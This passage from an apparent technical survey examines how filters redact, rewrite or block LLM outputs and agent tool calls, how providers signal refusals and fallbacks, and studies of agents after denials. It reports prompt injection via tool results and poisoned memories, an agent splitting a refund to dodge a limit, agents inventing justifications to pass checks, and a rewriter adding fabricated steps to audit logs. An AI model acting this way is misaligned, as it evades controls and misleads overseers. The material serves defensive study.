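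Some questions depend on the value the filter hides. If the filter invents an address for someone looking for a nearby pharmacy, the model will recommend a pharmacy in the wrong place. Jathanna's system handles such requests by changing the house number by two to eight, which keeps the search in the same neighbourhood but reveals roughly where the user lives.

In all these systems, the software has to put the real values back into the model's answer. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a service numbers its placeholders and keeps what it needs to map them back. This fails if the model changes a placeholder, or if it invents one, which has no original value to restore. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) therefore includes a benchmark that tests whether placeholders come back from a model intact and separately counts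 the ones the model invented.

Realistic names cause a different problem. If the model shortens Ashley Wise to "Ashley", the software has to recognise the first name alone, but replacing every "Ashley" would also corrupt a reference to Ashley County. Jathanna's system searches for the full name first, and looks for its parts only if the full name doesn't appear.

### Rewriting by a second model

When removing a single string isn't enough to sanitise a passage, a second model can rewrite it. This resembles the safe-completion training described earlier, except that another model edits the answer after it has been written. The rewritten text usually reads smoothly, so the next reader may not notice the change.

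In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rewriting to repair teams of agents after an attacker planted false information. Their system traces the damage to the messages where it began, has a model replace them, and reruns the later conversation that depended on them. They compared this with removing the harmful material. The table shows how often the team withstood the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Removing the material | Rewriting it and rerunning |
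|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Corrupted tool results | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| False memories | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Rewriting did better than removal by 7 to 10 percentage points, which Yan and colleagues attribute to removal also destroying useful information. Of these experiments, this comparison is the closest to a direct test of blocking against sanitising. But it favours rewriting, because most of the attacks involved quiz questions that the rewriting model could often answer by itself. A half-finished software project would be much harder to repair. The rerun probably matters too, because without it the other agents would have kept the conclusions they drew from the false messages.

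In one example, eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset. Three had false passages in their memories, and they persuaded enough of the others to turn a correct majority into a wrong one. PropGuard rewrote the first messages of those three and of one honest agent that it had mistaken for a source of the false information. After the rerun, all eight agreed on the correct answer. The mistake did no harm here, but the other agents could not detect that the honest agent's message had been replaced, because the instructions to the rewriting model forbid any mention of the attack or the repair.

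RedAct, the system described in *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026), does more to conceal its changes. It rewrites the logs that companies publish to show how an agent did its work, because competitors could copy valuable methods from them. One model call lists the secret formulas, thresholds and tools, and another rewrites the log without them. The instructions for the rewrite forbid brackets, ellipses and the word "REDACTED". In a log about the warming of a lake, one step originally named factor analysis as its method and included the start of the code. The rewritten step still mentions merging the data and grouping the variables, but it refers only to "the analysis" and replaces the code with the words "created analysis script".

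The method worked for its owners. Agents that learned from the raw logs completed about 72–74% of the steps in later tasks, compared with 68% for agents without any logs and 65.5–67.5% for agents that learned from the rewritten logs. The rewritten logs didn't help, and may have made the agents slightly worse. A company whose own agents learn from sanitised records would want to avoid that result.

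RedAct kept 91.0–96.6% of the evidence that an automatic check of the log needs, such as tool names and final answers. But two annotators who rated 50 of the logs for auditing gave them an average of only 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, 7 or 8 means that the main workflow is clear but some details are missing, while 5 or 6 means that a reader can roughly follow the agent but can't locate its errors.

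RedAct also adds steps that never happened, as a watermark that lets the owner later recognise a model trained on the log. In the published example, it adds a check of the computer's software and a made-up result at the start. This doesn't affect the final answer, but an auditor would think the agent had run the check.

There is a reasonable case for hiding redactions from an attacker, because a visible placeholder shows exactly where to guess. In Jathanna's test, a model that tried to recover 196 hidden values got three from text with visible placeholders and none from text with invented values. Telling a model that its prompt was anonymised may not help it much. Deußer and colleagues found no clear benefit from a note saying so, though the note was general and did not identify the missing values. Auditors and people who act on the text do need to know which parts to trust. The operator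 could give them a separate record of the changes without marking the text itself.

### What the remaining text reveals

A filter that deletes a particular phrase can miss the same information in different words. For example, a colleague's assistant might write that Sam can't meet on Tuesday because of "an appointment with an immigration lawyer". A filter that deletes the words "immigration lawyer" would still pass a version that says Sam is getting legal advice on a visa.

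Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured this kind of leak in *Facts Without Rules* (2026). In their scenarios, one agent summarises a conversation for another, which then writes something for an audience that should not learn a certain private fact. When asked to respect the restriction, GPT-5-mini included the forbidden phrases or close equivalents in 58 of 288 outputs, and a DeepSeek model did so in 42 of 288. Redacting the exact phrases reduced both counts to zero. But a judge model that also looked for paraphrases found probable leaks in 31 and 39 of the redacted outputs, or 11% and 14%.

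The judge tended to flag sensitive-sounding language that leaked nothing, so the researchers put more trust in human annotators. Two outside annotators checked 130 of the outputs. They agreed that ten contained a leak and disagreed about another 27, so the true leak rate is uncertain. Still, a filter that reported 0 leaks out of 288 clearly missed some.

Labelling each fact with who was allowed to read it worked much better. Neither model leaked in 48 outputs when the labels were correct, but the labels came from the researchers' answer key, which a real system wouldn't have. When 5% of the labels were wrong, two or three of the 48 outputs leaked. When the permissions were reversed, 44 of GPT-5-mini's outputs and 38 of DeepSeek's leaked.

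Warnings in ordinary sentences are also easy to lose. When an agent had to compress its summary to 25 words, it dropped 25% to 39% of the restrictions on how to use the facts, depending on the model, but almost none of the facts needed for the task. A note that an address is invented could be lost the same way, leaving the next agent with an address that looks real.

The weakness of exact matching has been known for years. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues (2022) built a filter to stop models from copying their training data word for word. It used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings a collection contains. The models could still reproduce the content with small changes in wording or style. The filter worked as designed, but people wanted to protect the information, which can be expressed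 in many different strings.

### Why ordinary prose loses less

The results for agents look hard to reconcile with those of Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), who found in *Redakto* that redaction did little harm. They trained three small classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case, then tested them on documents with the names, dates, places and organisations hidden. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.84–0.86 on the original text and 0.82–0.86 on the redacted text. Labels such as [PERSON] did the least damage overall, but even a plain XXXX lowered a classifier's score by no more than 0.02.

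The documents contained 86 private details on average, and the gap between original and redacted text stayed about the same in documents with many more. A second test, on what doctors were trying to do at each point in a consultation, also showed limited losses from redaction.

This is because these classifiers never had to use the hidden values. A court's finding rarely depends on the applicant's name, and the classifier only had to output yes or no. In SlotGuard's tests, the hidden path was often the answer itself. Saha and colleagues' results therefore hold for sorting and labelling documents, but they can't be extended to an agent that has to send an email or open a file. Even in prose, the redactor can remove useful information. In one of their examples, it mistook a patient's age for a date and changed "54-year-old female" to "[DATE] female", which would matter to a doctor.

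### When sanitising works

Sanitising works well when the secret is a distinct string and the reader can do without it. For example, a researcher can sort court judgments without knowing the applicants' names. If several people or places are hidden in the same text, numbered labels are better than a single marker for all of them.

When a program will use a masked value, a trusted component has to restore the original before the program runs. The placeholder should keep whatever the model needs for its next step, such as a file extension, and the component should reject any placeholder it didn't issue. If nothing can restore the value, it is safer to block the call. A masked update may destroy the only copy of Dana's address, whereas blocking the update leaves her record unchanged. The exception is a tool that doesn't need the detail. The weather service, for example, works just as well with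 the name of a city.

Invented values are suitable when the software will restore the originals before anyone relies on the text, but they are a bad choice for a record that people will consult later, because readers can't tell them from real values.

Deleting words is not enough to hide a secret topic, such as an illness or a planned dismissal. The filter has to account for the meaning of the whole passage and who will read it. A second model can try to write a safe version, but that version needs the same check as the original. If a mistake would be serious, it is better to withhold the passage.

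## What software receives when a filter intervenes

Withholding an answer is safe only if the program that requested it detects the block. A person in a chat window sees an apology, but a program must rely on the fields of the response, and providers use different fields to report a block. The providers' technical documentation is good evidence of what a program receives, because developers write their software to match it.

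### Three kinds of refusal from Claude

Web services attach a status code to every reply. A code of 200 means success, and codes in the 400s mean that something was wrong with the request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways a Claude model's service can turn a request down:

- If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the program gets an error with code 400.
- If the model itself declines, the program gets ordinary text.
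- If a classifier intervenes, the program gets a successful response with code 200, and the field `stop_reason` contains the word `refusal`.

A trained refusal therefore looks like any other answer, and a log that counts `refusal` signals leaves it out. A classifier's block looks like this, with some fields removed:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": { "category": "bio" },
  "content": [],
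  "model": "claude-fable-5"
}
```

The content is empty because the classifier acted before the model wrote anything. The category can be cybersecurity, biology, helping to build competing AI models, extracting the model's reasoning, or a general group for other harms. It can also stay blank permanently, so Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason rather than the category.

A developer who wants to understand a model's decisions might add a "reasoning" field to the output format or to a tool's inputs. This can trigger the category for extracting reasoning, because the classifier may treat the field as an attempt to copy the model's private reasoning. Anthropic doesn't recommend a second model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt.

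Anthropic's advice to discard partial text is sensible because a fragment can look complete. If a filter stopped the shop's assistant after it had listed 40 of the 100 customers who are owed refunds, a program that kept the list would leave out the other 60.

After a refusal, the developer must remove or reword the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, presumably because the application resends the whole conversation each time and the classifier flags the same text again. Clearing a short chat loses little, but an agent that has worked for three hours could lose its record of which files it has changed. If the trigger was in a document the agent read, removing that turn also removes the document.

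Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. If the block comes midway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far. If it comes before any output, the customer pays only in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories. Anthropic says that these charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it measured few false positives in these categories as of September 2026. A biologist still pays if the filter blocks a harmless request. Every refusal counts towards the customer's usage limits, even if Anthropic doesn't charge for it.

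### When a second model takes over midway

For an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told developers to write their own code to detect a block and retry with Sonnet 4. Developers using most newer models can now add a `fallbacks` setting, and Anthropic's servers retry within the same request. Developers can either accept Anthropic's recommended model for each category or name up to three models themselves.

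Only a classifier's block starts a fallback, so the program gets the usual error if the first model is overloaded. If the second model is overloaded during a fallback, the program gets the first model's refusal and a suggestion of which model to try. Fallbacks may therefore stop working at busy times for a customer with low usage limits on the second model.

Suppose the shop's assistant is streaming a report about suspicious logins. It has written three sentences and begun a call to a tool that searches the shop's logs when a classifier intervenes. With a fallback set up, the following happens:

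1. Anthropic's server closes the unfinished part and inserts a marker that names both models and the category of the refusal.
2. The second model receives the original request and the three sentences, but not the tool call or the first model's private reasoning.
3. It continues the report from the end of the third sentence.
4. On the next turn, the shop's software sends back the text and the marker, but leaves out the tool call and the reasoning that came before the marker.

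The partial text is therefore waste if the refusal is final, but the beginning of the answer if a second model takes over.

Anthropic doesn't explain why developers must drop the tool call, but the likely reason is that it has no result. The shop's software never ran the search, and the second model wrote the rest of the report without any record of it. The rule for tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers supports this explanation, because developers keep only the calls that have a result.

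This could cause trouble for software that runs each tool call as soon as it arrives. If the first model finishes a call that sends an email and a classifier then intervenes, the email has already been sent, but the second model has no record of it and might send another. Waiting for the whole response before running anything is safer.

Fallbacks work differently when the program doesn't stream.

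| When the filter intervenes | What the second model continues from | Where the program finds the second model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming, before any output | The original request | At the start of the response |
| Streaming, midway | The request and the first model's text | In the marker and the final usage record |
| Not streaming, midway | The original request | In the response's main `model` field |

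With streaming, the shop gets a report that two models wrote, whereas without it the second model writes the whole report and the first model's sentences are left out. A team that tests only without streaming and then launches with it has never tested the joined version. In the middle row, the start of the response already contains the first model's name, so software that reads the name only there will record the wrong model.

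Later turns may skip the first model. For about an hour, Anthropic's servers keep a record of which model answered and send further requests in that conversation straight to it. This saves the customer from paying for an attempt that would probably fail again, but one flagged sentence can also move an hour of harmless work to a less capable model. Those later turns carry no marker, because no model declined them. This routing isn't guaranteed, so the first model may answer again at any time.

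The `fallbacks` setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so when an agent delegates work, a helper agent can receive a plain refusal even though the setting protects the main agent.

Switching models also costs extra because each model has its own prompt cache, a processed copy of the conversation that the provider keeps to make the next request cheaper. The second model therefore has to process the conversation from the beginning. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this extra cost. Built-in fallbacks apply the refund automatically, but developers who write their own retry have to return a token within five minutes and keep the rest of the request almost unchanged.

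If tools on Anthropic's servers have already run, the refund token works only when the second model continues the partial answer, so that the tools don't run and cost money twice. Some requests don't allow this, for example because they require a fixed output format. The developer then has to give up the refund and pay for the tools to run again.

### Blocking and masking on Amazon Bedrock

Customers of Bedrock Guardrails choose one of three actions for each type of personal information: `BLOCK`, `ANONYMIZE` (which masks the value) or `NONE` (which only reports it). They can choose separately for prompts and answers. The shop could let employees include a customer's email address in a prompt but mask any email address in an answer.

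When the guardrail blocks something, the program receives a message that the customer wrote in advance. In AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a music service has banned heavy metal as a topic, and a request for a heavy metal playlist gets an apology where the model's answer would normally be. When the guardrail masks something, the program receives the model's answer with placeholders such as {EMAIL} in place of the masked text.

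Masked and blocked responses have the same stop reason, `guardrail_intervened`. Software that treats this as a failure will discard usable masked answers, and software that ignores it may save a blocked response's apology as if it were the answer.

To tell the two apart reliably, the developer has to turn on a detailed record called a trace, which contains the unmasked answer and every value the guardrail hid. The shop would therefore have to receive Dana's address again to confirm that the guardrail had masked it. AWS warns customers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of ordinary logs. If a customer turns on logging of model requests, the logs also keep the original prompt.

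When a developer attaches a guardrail to a conversation in this way, all of its filters, including those for personal data, banned topics and attacks hidden in prompts, skip tool calls and their results. To apply the same policy to an agent's actions, the developer has to add another check.

Filtering uses resources even when the model doesn't run. In the heavy metal example, the record shows that the blocked prompt used one unit of guardrail processing and no model tokens. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists `content_filtered` as a separate stop reason from `guardrail_intervened`, so a program needs to check for both.

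### Responses from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI sometimes delays a streamed answer while it runs extra checks on a user who may be breaking its rules. Streaming begins only if the answer passes. Otherwise, OpenAI stops the request before any text appears, so the program isn't left with a fragment. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers who have an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data that an error called `cyber_policy` can arrive in the middle of a stream. Their software needs a way to handle partial text.

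OpenAI can act against users as well as requests. Developers can tag each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. After a high-confidence violation, every later request with that identifier fails, and OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock a single identifier. Without identifiers, suspicious cybersecurity activity by one person can temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If an employee of the shop experimented with malware, the assistant could stop working for everyone else.

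Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets the user decide whether to switch models. During an extra check on GPT-5.6, it may offer to retry the request on a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. If an account sends many risky requests, the extra checks can apply to everything it sends to certain models, including questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity.

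Google reports a blocked prompt in a field called `blockReason` and a blocked answer in one called `finishReason`. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, `finishReason` distinguishes several causes, including `SAFETY` for the filters that customers can adjust and `SPII` for sensitive personal information. The filter clears the whole answer and sends the model no feedback, so an agent's model gets no information about the block unless the developer's software supplies it.

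Google's responses can include the scores behind a decision. In its example, the blocked answer scored 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but only 0.43 for severity. A developer who sees many blocks like this might decide the threshold is too strict. The adjustable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, and Google doesn't update them for a model version it has already released. A developer's tests should therefore stay valid longer than with Anthropic's classifiers, which can change while the model stays the same.

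On Azure, a blocked prompt returns an error with code 400, but a blocked answer returns a successful response in which `finish_reason` is `content_filter`. The answer is normally empty, though part of a long one may occasionally come back. A streamed answer stops after the text already sent. If a program requests several answers at once, the filter may remove one and leave the others, as an example in Microsoft's *Content filtering* shows.

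Microsoft's platform for building agents, Foundry, covers the tool calls that Bedrock leaves out. It can check the user's input, each tool call, each tool's response and the final output, although the two tool checks are still in preview. Foundry can either label flagged content or label and block it, but only the second option is available for agents. It could therefore block a tool call that contains Dana's address, but it couldn't damage her record by replacing the address with {EMAIL}.

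A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If a developer sets strict rules on the model and looser ones on the agent, only the looser rules apply to the agent.

### Programs that watch only for errors

Suppose the shop uses a model to summarise support calls and save each summary in the customer's file. A simplified version of the code might be:

```python
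try:
    reply = ask_model(transcript)
    save_summary(reply.text)
except ServiceError:
    alert_staff()
```

The program alerts staff only when the service returns an error. The table shows what the program would probably do if a filter blocked the summary, though the details depend on the software library that connects it to the model.

| Provider | Signal | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
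| Anthropic | `refusal` | Saves an empty or unfinished summary |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | `guardrail_intervened` | Saves the prepared apology |
| Google | `SAFETY` or another code | Saves a blank, or crashes because there is no text |
| Microsoft Azure | `content_filter` | Saves an empty or unfinished summary |
| OpenAI (cybersecurity check) | `cyber_policy` error | Alerts staff |

Azure is the easiest to get wrong, because a blocked prompt causes an error but a filtered answer does not. A developer who tests the program with a forbidden prompt will see the error and may conclude that the program handles every block. Sample code from Microsoft catches and prints errors, which works for a blocked prompt, but it never checks whether a filter removed the answer.

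Monitoring can also miss refusals. A dashboard that tracks error rates will show no increase even if Anthropic's classifiers block half the requests. In a batch job, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, a refused request has the status "succeeded".

One solution is to turn the signal into an error. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes an option in Pydantic AI, a software library for building agents, that does this even if the provider returned some text. Developers have to switch it on and make sure their error handling doesn't resend the request to the same model, which will usually refuse it again.

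When a second model serves as a fallback, Anthropic suggests logging every refusal and every answer from that model, then setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. If the gap widens, more blocked requests are ending without an answer.

### Which model gets the credit in a test

Researchers who test models must handle the same signals. Inspect, a testing tool made by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), normally treats a refusal as an ordinary output. The agent stops and the task usually scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* points out that this looks the same as a genuine failure. With fallbacks turned on, the first model can instead get credit for an answer that a second model wrote.

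Suppose a researcher gives Fable 5 100 hacking tasks. The filters block 40 of them, and Fable solves 45 of the other 60. When the researcher turns on fallbacks, Opus 4.8 solves 20 of the 40 blocked tasks.

| What the researcher counts | Score |
|---|---|
| All tasks, no fallback | 45% |
| All tasks, with fallback | 65% |
| Only the tasks that Fable answered | 75% |

The first two scores correctly describe what a customer would get with those settings, but neither measures Fable's own ability. The third includes only Fable's work, but the filters have removed the tasks that looked most dangerous, and those may also have been the hardest. Measuring Fable's own ability requires access without the filters.

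Inspect records both the model the researcher requested and the one that answered. It also counts the fallbacks in each task, including turns that went straight to the second model. This matters for agents because one task can involve hundreds of requests, and both models may have answered some of them.

Researchers can instead make Inspect treat a refusal as an error. By default, the first refusal then stops the whole test, so they need another setting to record it and continue. Inspect's cost estimates can also be too low when fallbacks are on, because they leave out refusals that come before any output, even in the categories where Anthropic charges for them.

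### How often filters intervene

Documentation describes the signals a program may receive but includes very little about how often they occur. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic but gives no figure. In a support answer, Microsoft says that harmless source code can occasionally trigger Azure's filter, but it doesn't give a rate either.

Anthropic's statement about low volumes of false positives in biology refers to the number of cases. If few customers work in biology, that number can be low even when the filter wrongly blocks a large share of their requests.

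Documentation can also be out of date. UK AISI says that a fallback model's response doesn't include the reason the first model refused, and that Opus 4.8 is the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. But Anthropic includes the reason in its marker and lists Opus 5 as another permitted fallback. A developer who depends on either detail should check a real response.

An operator can measure how often a filter intervenes in its own traffic, but counting refusals is not enough if the operator uses fallback models. If one refusal sends that turn and the next 30 turns of the conversation to a second model, the log contains one refusal and 31 answers from a model the operator didn't request.

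## Experiments on agents whose actions are blocked

The effect of blocking an agent's tool call depends on what the agent does next. A blocked chat reply usually ends the exchange, but an agent keeps running after a filter stops a call. It still has everything it needs to try again, unlike an agent that fails because redaction removed a value.

Suppose the shop's assistant may not refund more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval, and a filter stops it from refunding 120. The assistant could react in four ways:

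- It retries, sending the same refund again.
- It replans, for example by asking a manager to approve the refund.
- It gives up and tells the employee that it can't make the refund.
- It works around the rule by sending two refunds of 60 dollars.

Replanning and working around can look the same in a log, because in both cases the agent replaces the blocked call with calls the filter allows. They differ in whether the new calls respect the purpose of the rule. Researchers have good data on retrying and some on replanning, but much less on the other two.

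### Explaining a denial

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, counted what agents did each time their filter, LeanGuard, denied a tool call. LeanGuard checks every call before it runs. A language model drafted the filter's rules from written company policies, and people corrected them. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

A permit marks a kind of call that the agent may make, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules a call out. If $c$ is the proposed call together with the evidence about it, LeanGuard applies the permits $p$, requirements $r$ and forbids $f$ as follows:

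$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\;\land\;\text{no errors}.$$

An action is allowed only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and every check runs without an error. Missing data therefore leads to a denial. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program follows this definition, though the proof can't show that the rules match what the company meant.

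The evidence comes from the company's own records, so an agent can't meet a requirement just by writing that the customer agreed. In one example, a tool result contains a planted instruction to charge the cost of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the agent's call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer and sends a corrected call, which passes.

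The main experiment tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which another model plays the customer. Each model attempted each task once without a filter, once with a bare denial, with no information except that the call had not run, and once with feedback that included the broken rule and a hint. Each condition had 1,390 runs.

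| | No filter | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later went through | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When agents received feedback with a denial, they tried each denied action about 1.4 times on average, compared with about 1.6 times when they received a bare denial. They also recovered more often with feedback, meaning they met the missing requirement, for instance by looking up the customer, and then sent the call successfully. If feedback made no difference, an increase in recoveries this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

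The effect on finished tasks is less certain. A gap as large as the one between 68.9% and 70.9% would appear by chance about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). The gap amounts to 28 extra finished tasks, but there were only 14 extra recoveries, so recoveries could explain at most half of it. The rest may be luck, or feedback may also have led agents to other permitted calls.

Chance matters here because each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the simulated customer's replies vary. The largest model completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). Sankar and colleagues point out that in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, it never received a denial in the feedback condition. This is a convincing reason not to blame the feedback for the drop, but the same random variation could have produced some of the gains in the other four models.

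The smallest model hardly benefited from feedback, probably because it couldn't follow the explanations. With or without feedback, it recovered five times, and after 22% of denials it sent the same call and was refused again. Across all the models, feedback reduced that share from 30% to 22%.

Blocked calls are also a poor measure of prevented harm. When the researchers replayed the unfiltered runs, several hundred calls broke a rule, but only 33 had definitely run and changed a record. Many of the others called tools the agent didn't have. The true number of harmful calls could be higher, because the replay couldn't check whether the customer had agreed.

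Most of the loss in success was in the retail tasks, where the success rate fell from 73.9% without a filter to 66.0% with feedback. Success rose slightly in the airline and telecoms tasks. One of the retail rules was stricter than the company policy it came from and blocked 158 calls across the two filtered conditions, which may explain part of the drop.

### Denials that an agent cannot fix

Some actions should stay blocked, so a recovery rate of 9.1% is not necessarily too low. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 denials from the policy rules by what the agent would have needed to do to recover.

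| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use a tool from its own set | 534 |
| Take an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change a value in the call | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy does not allow the action | 153 |

In the last two rows, which make up about a fifth of the total, the best reaction is to drop the action. An agent that does so immediately has behaved correctly, but this is not counted as a recovery.

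The researchers also tested an automatic repair on the 252 calls with a wrong value. A program tries up to 32 small changes to each call and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. It found one for 88 calls, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method.

This is a form of sanitising that guarantees the edited call complies with the rules. The customer may not want the edited version, though, since someone may have a good reason to ask for a refund on a different card. Offering the repair to the agent as a suggestion would be safer than running it automatically. The researchers ran the search only after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same change by itself. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66.

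### How one denial leads to many

In a separate test of planted instructions, LeanGuard gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the user's prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in tool results fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of those tasks required changing a record. In telecoms, where tasks rarely required this, the rate stayed at 75%.

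Of the harmless tasks that agents solved only without the filter, 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard had refused to register the patient. Most later calls in those tasks failed because the records contained no such patient. LeanGuard stopped 36,511 calls in the harmless medical tasks, largely because it had refused to register patients. An operator who sees that many blocked calls should check the first denial in each task before concluding that the agent is out of control. These blocked calls are also an extreme case of the clustering that makes simple formulas for compounding false positives unreliable.

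### Fifty blocked calls in a row

Feedback can do little good if it is wrong. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemma 4, an open-weight model, had to book an economy flight. DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against written rules, was the filter. The airline's manual required the agent to list the details and get the user's confirmation before changing the booking database. DynaGuard applied this rule to every call, including searches for flights.

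Gemma cycled through the same three look-ups, and DynaGuard blocked all of them. After 45 calls the test software told Gemma to finish, but Gemma continued to the limit of 50 without booking a flight or ending the task. DynaGuard gave a reason for its decisions, but Gemma had no way to satisfy a demand that the manual didn't make. DynaGuard had access only to the calls that had run, so it couldn't detect that it had already blocked the same request many times. A simple counter of repeated calls, kept outside DynaGuard, would have caught the loop after a few calls.

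In one of several runs, Anand and colleagues measured the share of 47 workplace tasks that an agent completed correctly five times out of five. The share was 51% for Gemma without a filter and 28% with the DynaGuard filter.

It managed 72% with MENTOR, the researchers' own filter. MENTOR turns the manual into formal rules, tracks the remaining steps, and answers each blocked call with a specific call it would allow. For example, one user asks for business class on a short flight, which the manual permits only for an urgent business need. MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the same flight in economy. Another filter, AgentSpec, blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight.

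MENTOR can also prevent an agent from giving up too soon by blocking the call that ends the task while required steps remain. In these tests it stopped blocking that call after 25 calls, which lets the agent end the task if a step proves impossible.

When the booking tool itself rejected business class with the explanation that it required an urgent need, agents without a filter often invented one. DynaGuard blocked the invented reason in ten runs and accepted it in two. Telling an agent which condition it has failed is therefore risky unless the filter can check that condition against something the agent didn't write. LeanGuard uses company records for this, and MENTOR uses the user's original request.

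MENTOR needs a capable model to translate the manual, and compliance dropped with weaker ones. Llama 3.1, the weakest agent tested, sometimes failed to follow the written suggestions. It did better when MENTOR changed its next-token probabilities to make forbidden calls unlikely, but this only works if the operator has access to those probabilities.

### Feedback with a limit on retries

A limit on retries prevents a loop of 50 calls. Three other studies combined feedback with such a limit, and their results differ widely.

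In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer. They created 45 tasks from 40 ordinary ones that the agent could already do, changing the files or settings so that an easy way of finishing would cause damage. In one, the user asks the agent to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history, which now also contains entries that must stay. When the filter blocked an action, the agent received feedback and could propose two more. If the filter rejected those too, the task ended as a failure.

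The agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely both with and without the filter. The number it completed unsafely fell from 17 to 15 with the filter, and the limit ended the other two runs. The filter turned one unsafe result into a safe one. Without the filter, the agent had completed one of the two halted tasks safely and the other unsafely.

The retry loop had little opportunity to help because the agent got feedback only when the filter blocked an action, and the filter seldom detected the danger. On a separate set of 58 actions from similar tasks, the filter labelled only half correctly.

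Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, used a filter mainly to catch mistakes. Most of them work at Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. Before each tool call, their filter checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call is redundant. The agent gets up to two retries. If those fail, the call stays blocked and the system alerts a person.

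Without the filter, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 of 580 scenarios. With the filter, it passed 30 of the other 151 but failed two of the 429. Across six models, the filter raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

The two lost scenarios give a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but this rate is based on finished scenarios rather than calls. If the filter wrongly stopped a call and the agent got past it on the next try, the scenario still counted as a pass. The operator would pay for the extra attempts, which the published rate leaves out. The evaluation may also be biased, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, created the scenarios, ran the filter and judged the results. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a shared preference.

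*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains, in a study of harmful instructions planted inside legitimate tasks. Its filter can let a plan proceed, refuse it, or send it back with an explanation of which part is unsafe. When a plan is sent back, the agent writes a new one, up to three times per step. If the filter still hasn't approved a plan, the task ends.

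The table compares the three designs. The figures for Sun and colleagues are averages over four agents and two ways of planting the instructions.

| Study | Retries allowed | Harm without and with the filter | Success without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | 2 | 37.8% and 33.3% of tasks completed unsafely | 62.2% and 62.2% |
| Naik and colleagues | 2 | No separate figure | 74.0% and 78.8% |
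| Sun and colleagues | 3 | 74.45% and 10.42% of attacks succeeded | 28.45% and 68.60% |

The results differ partly because the attacks in Sun and colleagues' tests derailed most of the unprotected agents, so blocking an attack could also save the task. The planted text was also an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions, and the agent could stay safe by carrying on with its original job. The altered desktops contained no suspicious text, and a harmful action could look like normal progress.

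Sun and colleagues also tested a different filter, TS-Guard, in the same retry loop, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Attacks succeeded slightly less often than with their own filter, but the agent refused about nine tasks in ten and finished only about 1% of the legitimate ones. With their own filter, it finished about 61%. Both versions allowed retries, so the higher completion rate must come from their filter's ability to identify which part of a plan to remove.

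In these tests, 93.4% of the 1,885 requests for an update led to a final verdict after one more revision, and only 2.5% reached the retry limit. A final verdict could be a refusal, so these figures don't mean that 93.4% of the plans were repaired. But they do suggest that a limit of two or three retries does little harm when the filter's feedback is accurate.

When the feedback is wrong, a limit on calls only saves time. It would have ended Gemma's booking attempt after a few calls instead of 50, but the user would still have had no flight. An alert to a person, as in Naik and colleagues' design, could allow the task to be completed if somebody answers it.

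### When the provider ends the run

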